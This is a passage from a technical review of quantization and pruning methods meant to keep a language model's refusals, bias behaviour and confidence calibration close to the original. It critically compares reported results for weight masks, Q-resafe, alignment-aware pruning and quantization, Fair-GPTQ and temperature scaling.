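Al Hakim and colleagues report the largest bias improvements on StereoSet and on Jigsaw, a test of toxicity judgements. On StereoSet, all three original models already scored between 49.8 and 51.1, close to the neutral score of 50. Compression with AWQ moved Llama-3.1-8B from 49.8 to 50.4, and protecting the marked weights brought it to 50.0.

These scores look like the result of random choices. The paper says that a model taking the test picks one of three continuations, two of which are related to the context. Choosing at random would give a related one 66.7% of the time, and every build in the audit picked one 65.7% to 67.3% of the time. The Gemma-7B build that wrote nonsense scored 66.2% on this measure and 49.7 for stereotypes. If ruining a model barely changes its StereoSet scores, a half-point change after protection is not evidence that protection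 affected bias.

In the Jigsaw test, the model judges whether comments are toxic. The bias score, based on AUROC, measures how well it separates toxic from harmless comments that mention particular groups. Gemma-7B scored 0.487 at full precision, 0.412 with AWQ and 0.477 with protection. Protection recovered most of the loss, but even the full-precision model did no better than chance. The appendix gives 0.580 for the same full-precision model and 0.519 for AWQ, without explaining the difference.

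The original models showed more measurable bias on CrowS-Pairs, choosing the stereotyped sentence in 61–65% of the English pairs. Neither AWQ nor the protected builds changed that share by more than 1.7 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,676 pairs.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found a rise in BBQ bias in Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ, so MBBQ should have been the most informative test. In the English version of MBBQ, however, the same model's bias score was −0.2 at full precision, 0.2 with AWQ and 0.1 with protection, on the same scale. Because AWQ changed the score so little, the trial did not test protection against the kind of bias damage best supported by evidence.

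### Smaller shares, SNIP and a reversed ranking

Al Hakim and colleagues also protected 40% and 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, and compared their own score with SNIP, which Chen and colleagues use. The table gives harmful-answer rates in per cent. The row for no protection is the plain AWQ build, and the row for all weights is the original model.

| Share at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, own score | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, own score | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
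|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| All | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

Plain AWQ hadn't increased harmful answers on either test, so there was no damage for the masks to prevent. The similar results from protecting 20% and 60% therefore don't show that small masks work as well as large ones. Protecting a larger share should also make the build more like the original, but nearly all the protected builds gave fewer harmful answers than either the original or plain AWQ, whatever the share. This again suggests that the protected builds had something in common besides their exact weights.

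The 20% build also scored lower on SafetyBench than the unprotected build (73.8% against 75.9%), a difference larger than sampling error. Either the mask removed errors that had been offsetting others, or the builds differed in some other way. A random mask of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the trial didn't include one.

At every share, SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer and the paper's own score did better on HEx-PHI. The largest gap on HEx-PHI is 20 harmful answers against 28, which could be due to chance. The paper concludes that its score outperforms SNIP, especially on bias. But the SNIP mask targeted only safety, so the comparison on bias doesn't show which formula is better.

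The trial's closest substitute for a control mask is a reversed ranking, which protects the weights that matter more for general text than for bias. With β at 1, this is the bias ranking in reverse, so two 60% masks from opposite ends share only the middle 20% of the weights. In Gemma-7B, the reversed mask gave a StereoSet score of 51.6, compared with 50.5 for plain AWQ and 50.2 for the usual mask. The scores fall in the hoped-for order, but the differences amount to about 30 items on a test where even a broken model's score hardly changed.

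### Q-resafe with weights kept at 16 bits

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, has two versions. One keeps the marked weights at 16 bits, which tests protection directly. Most of the results come from the other version, which retrains the marked weights after compression.

For the version without retraining, they ranked the full-precision models' weights by SNIP, kept the highest-ranked at 16 bits and rounded the others. They don't report what share they kept, but it was presumably their default of 60%. They tested the models on harmful requests under six sampling settings that make refusals less reliable. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers across the six.

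| Build | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 36.4 | 15.9 |
| 4-bit AWQ, marked weights protected | 25.0 | 10.3 |
| 8-bit AWQ | 34.6 | 15.8 |
| 8-bit AWQ, marked weights protected | 22.5 | 9.9 |

Here the unprotected builds lost refusals, while the protected ones refused at almost exactly the original rates. Protection undid 97% of the loss caused by 4-bit compression in Llama-2-7B and 90% in Gemma-7B. On its face, this is the best published evidence that keeping marked weights exact can prevent a loss of refusal.

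The 8-bit results cast doubt on that reading. Rounding to 8 bits produces errors about 17 times smaller than rounding to 4, yet the harmful-answer rate rose nearly as much in both models. If rounding caused the losses, the 8-bit builds should have been close to the originals, as they were in most other audits. The software, the prompt format or something else about the unprotected AWQ builds may have caused most of the increase. The protected builds might then have recovered because they ran in the same software as the originals.

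The two trials also produced different results for Gemma-7B, the only model they share. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit AWQ raised its harmful-answer rate by six points. Al Hakim and colleagues varied the sampling settings in a similar way on HEx-PHI and found that the rate fell by 0.7 points. The trials used different requests and judges, but such a large gap in apparent damage makes it hard to say how much damage a mask had to repair.

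Comparisons with a random mask and an 8-bit build run in the same software would have settled much of this. The protected model's size is the other problem. With 60% of its weights protected, Llama-2-7B would take about 8.8 GB, compared with 12.6 GB for the original and 6.0–6.5 GB for the 8-bit builds whose sizes the paper lists.

### Retraining the marked weights

The retraining version of Q-resafe starts with a compressed model that already answers harmful requests. Both the original and the compressed model reply to the same prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that works on pairs of replies, then makes the original's reply more likely relative to the compressed model's. The loss for each prompt x is

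−log σ(c·[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))])

where a is the original's reply, b is the compressed model's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities π come from the model in training and π₀ from the compressed model it started as, and c is a constant. The loss falls when training makes a more likely than it was at the start, or b less likely. During training, the method periodically recalculates which weights to mark.

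Chen and colleagues used a set of ordinary conversations to update a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, varying the share of weights they updated. The original model had a harmful-answer rate of 0.3% and scored 6.65 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality.

| Share updated | Harmful answers (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
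| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Updating the top 20% removed about two thirds of the increase in harmful answers. The 42.2% result came from a build with no retraining, and the 1.6% result came from updating every weight without identifying any. The contrast between them therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. The table shows that retraining works and that restricting it to 60% of the weights saves time with little loss of safety.

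This result doesn't show that the marked weights are responsible for refusal, because a random 20% might have worked as well after retraining, as random attention heads often did for Wang and Veitch. The MT-Bench score also rose well above the original model's, so the retraining did more than restore lost behaviour.

Restricting the updates to marked weights is difficult because the method stores the change to each matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, A and B, and a single number in A affects a whole row of that product. The published algorithm masks A and B during training but then adds their entire product to the compressed weights, so the share of weights that change may be larger than the share listed.

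Much of the 42.2% may come from causes other than rounding. Chen and colleagues report almost the same figure, 42.3%, for QLoRA, which freezes a 4-bit model and trains small additions to it. In this case, the training used ordinary conversations. In another of their tests, NF4, the 4-bit format that QLoRA normally uses, gave 23.9% without this training. Wei and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B-chat even on ordinary conversations can weaken refusal.

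On a QLoRA build, Q-resafe and ordinary DPO both reduced harmful answers to 2.4%, but Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours and DPO took 3.8. The retrained weights go back into the low-precision format, so the 4-bit build takes 3.5 GB. This version therefore requires extra training time but little extra storage.

The paper says its appendix compares mixed-precision methods, but the experiment there applies the retraining patch to three existing formats. Harmful answers fell from 19.2% to 5.2% with LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. There is no comparison between protected weights and a uniform build of the same size.

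### Exempting channels from pruning

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested protection in a different kind of compression. Their method extends Probe Pruning, in which the parts to skip are selected while the model is running. Probe Pruning first passes a few important tokens through a few layers to estimate which channels the current input needs, then skips the others in the full calculation.

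The extension, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, checks whether the input looks harmful. It measures each channel's energy, meaning the sum of its squared activations, and divides by the total to get a distribution p. It compares p with stored distributions for harmful and harmless prompts using Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that p is (0.6, 0.4) over two channels, the harmful distribution is (0.7, 0.3) and the harmless one is (0.3, 0.7). The divergences are 0.02 and 0.19, so the input looks harmful. (The inequality printed in the paper has the two divergences the wrong way round, but the description makes the intention clear.)

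When an input looks harmful, the method exempts from pruning the 30% of channels with the most energy on harmful prompts. It chooses the other channels to keep by the usual pruning score. With 30% pruning, it keeps 70% of the channels for every input, so the gain in refusals doesn't come from extra computation.

At this setting, Patel and colleagues report that the exemptions raised refusals of jailbreak prompts by 13% to 50% relative to Probe Pruning in three models. In the best case, the refusal rate was 57%, compared with 38% for Probe Pruning and 32% for random pruning. The paper's text gives two different sets of gains for Llama-2-7B, one of which is presumably for Qwen2.5-14B.

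They also measured how accurately the pruned models handled harmful and harmless prompts, taking the unpruned model's behaviour as correct. This tests preservation better than measuring refusal alone.

| Model | Channels pruned | Probe Pruning (%) | With exemptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15% | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 82.0 | 85.8 |

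The exemptions helped in all four cases and helped Llama-2-7B the most, but at 30% pruning that model still handled a quarter of the prompts differently from the original. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these results, and the paper doesn't give intervals or the number of test prompts.

It is also unclear whether the exempted channels are related to refusal. A channel can be very active on harmful prompts because it is active on nearly all text, or because jailbreak prompts share a style. A fairer control would exempt the channels most active on harmless prompts, or a random 30%, whenever the check flags an input. The method is also less useful to developers short of memory, because the pruned channels change with the input and the whole model has to stay available, even though each calculation uses only part of it.

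### Whether a small share is enough

None of these trials shows that protecting a small share of weights is enough. The smallest share that Al Hakim and colleagues tested was 20%, in a model whose English refusals AWQ had hardly changed. Protecting even that share takes about as much memory as using the uniform Q6_K format. Chen and colleagues had a loss to repair, but they probably protected 60%, and their 20% result came from retraining. Patel and colleagues exempted 30% of the channels from pruning, which is weak evidence of how many weights need extra bits.

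Xu and colleagues protected two cache layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Their result is stronger evidence for a small share, but the cache stores activations instead of weights. The closest comparison for weights is Kaya's 6-bit recipe, which did not reduce the shift, but Kaya did not choose the matrices for their role in refusal.

None of these trials tested a mask of 1–5% of the weights chosen for refusal, which would be small enough to compete with 5-bit builds on memory. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) proposes identifying safety neurons, tracking how quantization changes their activations and then keeping them at higher precision. Le leaves this for a later stage and reports no results for it.

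## Protecting the behaviour without marking weights

Several methods try to protect a behaviour while leaving every weight at 4 bits. In the approximation Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ, a mask sets some of the errors eᵢ to zero, but a quantizer can instead choose errors that harm the behaviour less. This takes no extra memory, and the build runs on ordinary software. A developer can also correct a build's confidence afterwards, or make several builds and keep the best one.

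### Steering a build away from the unaligned model

*Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that compares the quantized model with two full-precision models. One is the aligned chat model that the developer wants to compress. The other is the pretrained model that the chat model was made from, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

The method doesn't retrain the weights. It multiplies them by a matrix T before rounding and multiplies the activations by the inverse of T:

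WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, the output would stay exactly the same, so T affects only the rounding errors. AWQ's rescaling of channels is a simple case of this. The method looks for the transformations that minimise

L = KL(aligned ‖ build) − α·KL(pretrained ‖ build)

The first Kullback–Leibler divergence pulls the build towards the aligned model, and covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under that model. The second pushes the build away from the pretrained model, and covers the 500 tokens on which the two full-precision models differ most. Within each set, the method rescales the probabilities to sum to one. α is 0.75 in the main experiments.

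Suppose only two opening tokens matter, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. The aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 90%, and the pretrained model gives it 30%.

| Build's probability of refusing | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| 90%, like the aligned model | 0.00 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| 98% | 0.08 | 2.13 | −1.52 |

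The loss is lower at 98% than at 90%, so minimising it favours a build that refuses more than the original. Wee and colleagues claim that with α at 1 and the whole vocabulary included, the loss is lowest when the build matches the aligned model, but the example contradicts this too. The overshoot is limited in practice because T can change only the rounding errors. Even so, users of the method should check how often the build refuses harmless requests.

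The trials rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does much more damage than rounding weights alone. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. OSTQuant uses the same kind of transformation with a general-purpose loss.

| Chat model | Original | GPTQ | OSTQuant | Alignment-Aware Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
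| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 35.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 38.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

Only the gain over OSTQuant in Llama-3.1-8B is clearly larger than sampling error, and it is probably an overestimate because Wee and colleagues chose α and the number of tokens using the same model and test. The other four values of α gave scores of 58.1 to 59.0, so their gains over OSTQuant were closer to one point than to 2.6.

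SafetyBench also doesn't measure refusal. Wee and colleagues measure it with harmful-answer rates on AdvBench, but plot these for only one model, Qwen2-7B. They report that their method did best, which is promising but doesn't yet show that the method preserves refusal in general.

The method takes little compute or data. For Llama-2-7B it took 26 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with about 22 for OSTQuant. It needs only 128 passages of Wikipedia text and no harmful requests, but it also needs the pretrained model, which some developers don't publish.

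### Choosing doubtful questions as quantizer data

Doubt-Preserving Quantization changes only the quantizer data and leaves GPTQ as it is. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* introduces it as a way to keep a model's confidence and its decisions about whether to answer. The full-precision model first answers 1,024 candidate questions, half from a school science test and half from SQuAD2, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Each question then gets a doubt score

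b = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the model's two favourite options. A question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.98, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.10. Doubtful questions aren't the same as hard ones, because a model can be 95% sure of a wrong answer.

The quantizer data usually consists of 128 texts. In the mixture called r75, 96 are the most doubtful questions, each followed by the model's preferred option or options, and 32 are ordinary passages or random questions. The mixture r50 has 64 of each. The paper argues for mixing because the data should resemble the build's intended use. If a share θ of the cases in use and a share r of the quantizer data are borderline, the average loss on the two can differ by at most |θ − r|, for a loss between 0 and 1. This favours setting r equal to θ, but it doesn't guarantee a good build, since the loss could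 be high on both.

The experiments cover eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, nine benchmarks and 22 comparison methods, mostly GPTQ with different quantizer data. The table shows how often 4-bit builds chose the same option as the original. On SQuAD2, the choice is whether the passage answers the question. The six multiple-choice tests contain only answerable questions.

| Quantizer data | Agreement on SQuAD2 (%) | Agreement on six multiple-choice tests (%) |
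|---|---|---|
| r75 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| r50 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Questions with the lowest top probability | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Random questions in the test's format | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Least doubtful questions, as a control | 81.8 | 83.3 |

The best recipe depends on the behaviour to be kept. r75 ranks first on SQuAD2 but last of these five on the multiple-choice tests, where even choosing the least doubtful questions works about as well as the other recipes. Selecting questions by doubt therefore seems to bring no particular benefit when every question has an answer.

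On SQuAD2, Wikipedia text gave 74.5% agreement, while one set of random questions and answers gave 82.7%, so most of the improvement over Wikipedia comes from using questions at all. The rest depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without it, average agreement under r75 rises to 93.6%, which implies that the r75 version of Llama-3.2-1B agreed with the original on only about 24% of questions. Among the other seven models, a general method that picks texts with varied activations reached 92.9%, 0.7 points below r75.

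With AWQ, the choice of data mattered less. Agreement on SQuAD2 was 85.5% with r75 and 84.8% with Wikipedia text, and accuracy was slightly higher with Wikipedia text. The smaller effect is plausible because AWQ uses only the average size of the activations. For a GPTQ build that has to abstain on some questions, adding borderline questions to the quantizer data is an easy experiment. Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent for refusal, which would mean adding borderline harmful and harmless requests.

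### Adding fairness to the rounding objective

Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, added a term for social bias to GPTQ's objective. The quantizer data consists of paired sentences, such as a stereotype about one group and the same sentence about another. If X₀ and X₁ hold the activations for the two sentences, the method looks for the rounded matrix W′ that minimises

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

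The first two terms are GPTQ's usual error on each sentence. The third measures how differently the rounded matrix treats the pair.

Suppose the sentences differ in a single input, which is 1 for "he" and 0 for "she". Its weight is 0.36, and the allowed values are multiples of 0.1. The usual squared error is lower for 0.4 (0.0016) than for 0.3 (0.0036). With α = 0.1, the fairness term adds 0.016 for 0.4 but only 0.009 for 0.3. The totals are 0.0176 and 0.0126, so the weight becomes 0.3, and the gap between the two outputs shrinks from 0.36 to 0.30.

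The term penalises the whole gap, including any in the original model, so minimising it favours a build less biased than the original. To preserve the original gap instead, one could replace W′ with W′ − W in the third term. The weight in the example would then round to 0.4.

Proskurina and colleagues applied the method to the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, using 4,212 pairs from StereoSet. They ran ordinary GPTQ on the same sentences to isolate the effect of the objective. The main test was UnQover, where the correct answer is "unknown", as it is for BBQ's ambiguous questions. Each table cell gives accuracy for the original model, GPTQ and Fair-GPTQ.

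| Chat model | UnQover (%) | BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 / 14.0 / 26.7 | 37.8 / 48.6 / 49.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 / 33.3 / 58.9 | 70.3 / 64.6 / 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 / 71.7 / 73.6 | 70.3 / 63.7 / 65.5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the fairness term recovered about four fifths of a 16-point loss on UnQover, one of the clearest repairs of bias-related damage reported for any method. On BBQ, it recovered less than half of the loss in Mistral-7B and about a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B scored far higher on UnQover than the original model, which may be welcome but means that the original behaviour wasn't preserved. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would score 100% on UnQover, so the result should also be checked on questions that the text does answer.

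Two further tests support the method. When Proskurina and colleagues paired unrelated sentences, bias did not fall, although general performance dropped more. When they rebuilt Mistral-7B five times with different samples of pairs, UnQover accuracy varied little and averaged 49.0%, compared with 29.1% for GPTQ. The method slightly reduces general ability. Perplexity rose from 5.88 to 6.29 in Mistral-7B and from 7.59 to 8.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, but hardly changed in Llama-3.1-8B.

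Applying the fairness term to only the two lowest and two highest layers of Mistral-7B raised UnQover accuracy by 1.4 points for gender and 4.1 for race, while applying it to every layer raised accuracy by 31.4 and 24.2 points. The four layers were chosen by position, and a different four might have worked better, but the result doesn't support the idea that a small part of this model controls its bias and that a mask could cover just that part.

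### Correcting confidence after compression

For temperature scaling, a developer runs the build on questions with known answers and finds the temperature that makes the right answers most probable overall. Suppose a build assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers on 100 two-option questions but gets only 75 right. At 90% confidence, the two logits differ by ln 9, or 2.20, while at 75% they differ by ln 3, or 1.10. A temperature of 2 halves the difference, which lowers the confidence to exactly 75%.

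If the build answers another 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right, a temperature of 2 would lower its confidence on them to 60%. The best single temperature for all 200 questions would be about 1.73.

| Questions | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 75% | 90% | 78% |
| Second 100 | 70% | 70% | 62% |

ECE falls only from 0.075 to 0.055, because the correction for the first group worsens calibration in the second. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) makes the same criticism of temperature scaling in general, and varies the temperature according to how each answer's confidence ranks among those of the other answers.

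Few figures exist for recalibrated builds. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that developers can recalibrate models after quantization, and takes this to mean that the distortion is systematic rather than random. Khan and T's logistic curve for Qwen3-0.6B is one example. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection* fitted a temperature for each combination of model and dataset. Across the six multiple-choice tests, the ECE of NF4 builds went from 0.015 above the original's to 0.050 below it. A developer who has to use one temperature for all kinds of questions should expect a smaller improvement.

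A well-calibrated build can also be less like its original. In the same study, another way of setting the temperature left every answer unchanged but raised the average change in the margin between the top two options from 0.15 to 0.24. More flexible corrections raised accuracy from 68.3% to about 70% but lowered agreement with the original from 82.5% to about 77%. If other software relies on the original's scores, for example to decide when to abstain, the developer has to choose between preserving those scores and calibrating them to the correct answers.

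The original model can also serve as the reference instead of known answers. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) searched for the sampling temperature and top-p (a cutoff that discards unlikely tokens) that bring a build's token probabilities closest to the original's. In a 3-bit build of Qwen3-4B, the most likely token usually matched the original's, and a lower temperature would have suited those cases. When the top token had changed, a higher temperature worked better because it gave the original's choice more probability. These cases were rare but accounted for most of the divergence, so the best overall temperature was 1.01, although the user had asked for 0.6.

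Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 29.9% to 52.4%, mainly because the build stopped repeating itself. The original model scored 95.8%. Athmaram and colleagues found large gains only in builds that repeated themselves, and they did not aim to calibrate confidence. A higher sampling temperature could also weaken refusal, so a developer would have to test refusals again at the new setting.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the most likely token stays the same. If the model always picks that token, changing the temperature can't restore a lost refusal or change the number the model writes after "Confidence:".

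### Keeping the build that behaves most like the original

The simplest alternative is to make several builds with different quantizers, formats and group sizes, and keep the one closest to the original. The choice of quantizer often matters more than any special loss. In Wee and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, switching from GPTQ to OSTQuant raised SafetyBench accuracy by 20.9 points, while the alignment loss added 2.6. On the six multiple-choice tests, plain NF4 agreed with the original 86.4% of the time, more than any of the doubt-based GPTQ recipes, even though it uses no data to quantize the model. In Kaya's results, the shift in refusal also differed greatly between formats that take up similar storage.

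The comparison should include churn (100% minus agreement with the original) as well as shift. A developer also needs a separate limit for each behaviour: harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, biased answers, abstention and the ranking of answers by confidence. The best choice is then the smallest build that meets every limit.

As with masks, the build that scores best needs a second test on new prompts. Suppose six builds all have a true refusal shift of five points, and each is tested on 400 prompts with 10% churn. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the smallest of the six measured shifts will be about three points on average.

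If no 4-bit build passes, the next options are smaller quantization groups or a 5-bit format, followed by 8-bit quantization, which has mostly preserved refusal and calibration.

### Comparison with marked weights

| Approach | Data | Computation | Extra memory | Evidence of keeping the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked weights at 16 bits | Prompts for the behaviour, usually general text too | Gradients for every weight | At least 12 bits per marked weight | Refusal, with doubts about the baseline; little for bias; none for confidence |
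| Alignment-Aware Quantization | 128 ordinary passages and the pretrained model | 26 minutes for 7 billion weights | None | Safety knowledge; refusal in one model |
| Doubt-Preserving Quantization | 1,024 candidate questions | One run over the candidates, then GPTQ | None | Decisions about whether a question has an answer |
| Fair-GPTQ | Paired sentences | Similar to GPTQ | None | Part of the lost abstention on bias tests |
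| Temperature scaling | Questions with known answers | Very little | One number | Average calibration, but not the ranking of answers |
| Choosing among builds | Test prompts for each behaviour | One test run per build | None at 4 bits, about 4 GB per 8 billion weights at 8 bits | Any behaviour the developer tests, if some build passes |

No method in the table has good evidence for all three behaviours. These methods are still easier to justify than a mask, because most take little effort and a failed attempt doesn't make the compressed model larger. Retraining, as in Q-resafe, also adds little storage, but it can change much more than the behaviour it is meant to restore.

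Marking weights is the better choice when the next uniform format doesn't fit in memory. With a limit of 5 GB, Llama-3.1-8B in Q4_K_M leaves 0.08 GB free, which is far too little to move up to Q5_K_M but enough to keep all the value matrices at 8 bits. If every 4-bit build loses refusals, and restoring the value matrices repairs the loss better than restoring an equal number of random weights, the developer should protect them.

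A mask may also be the only workable option if a developer has to use a particular file format or doesn't have the pretrained model that the alignment loss requires. If compression has changed how the model ranks its answers by confidence, temperature scaling can't restore the ranking, and it would be reasonable to try a confidence mask after changes to the quantizer data have failed. Protecting weights also aims to preserve the original model's behaviour, whereas the alignment loss and Fair-GPTQ can push the compressed model beyond it, which matters if the original has already been approved for use.

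A mask on the weights does not reduce the errors caused by rounding activations. Paxton and colleagues' largest change in abstention came from a build that rounded both weights and activations, so with such builds the developer should first try leaving the activations at 16 bits.
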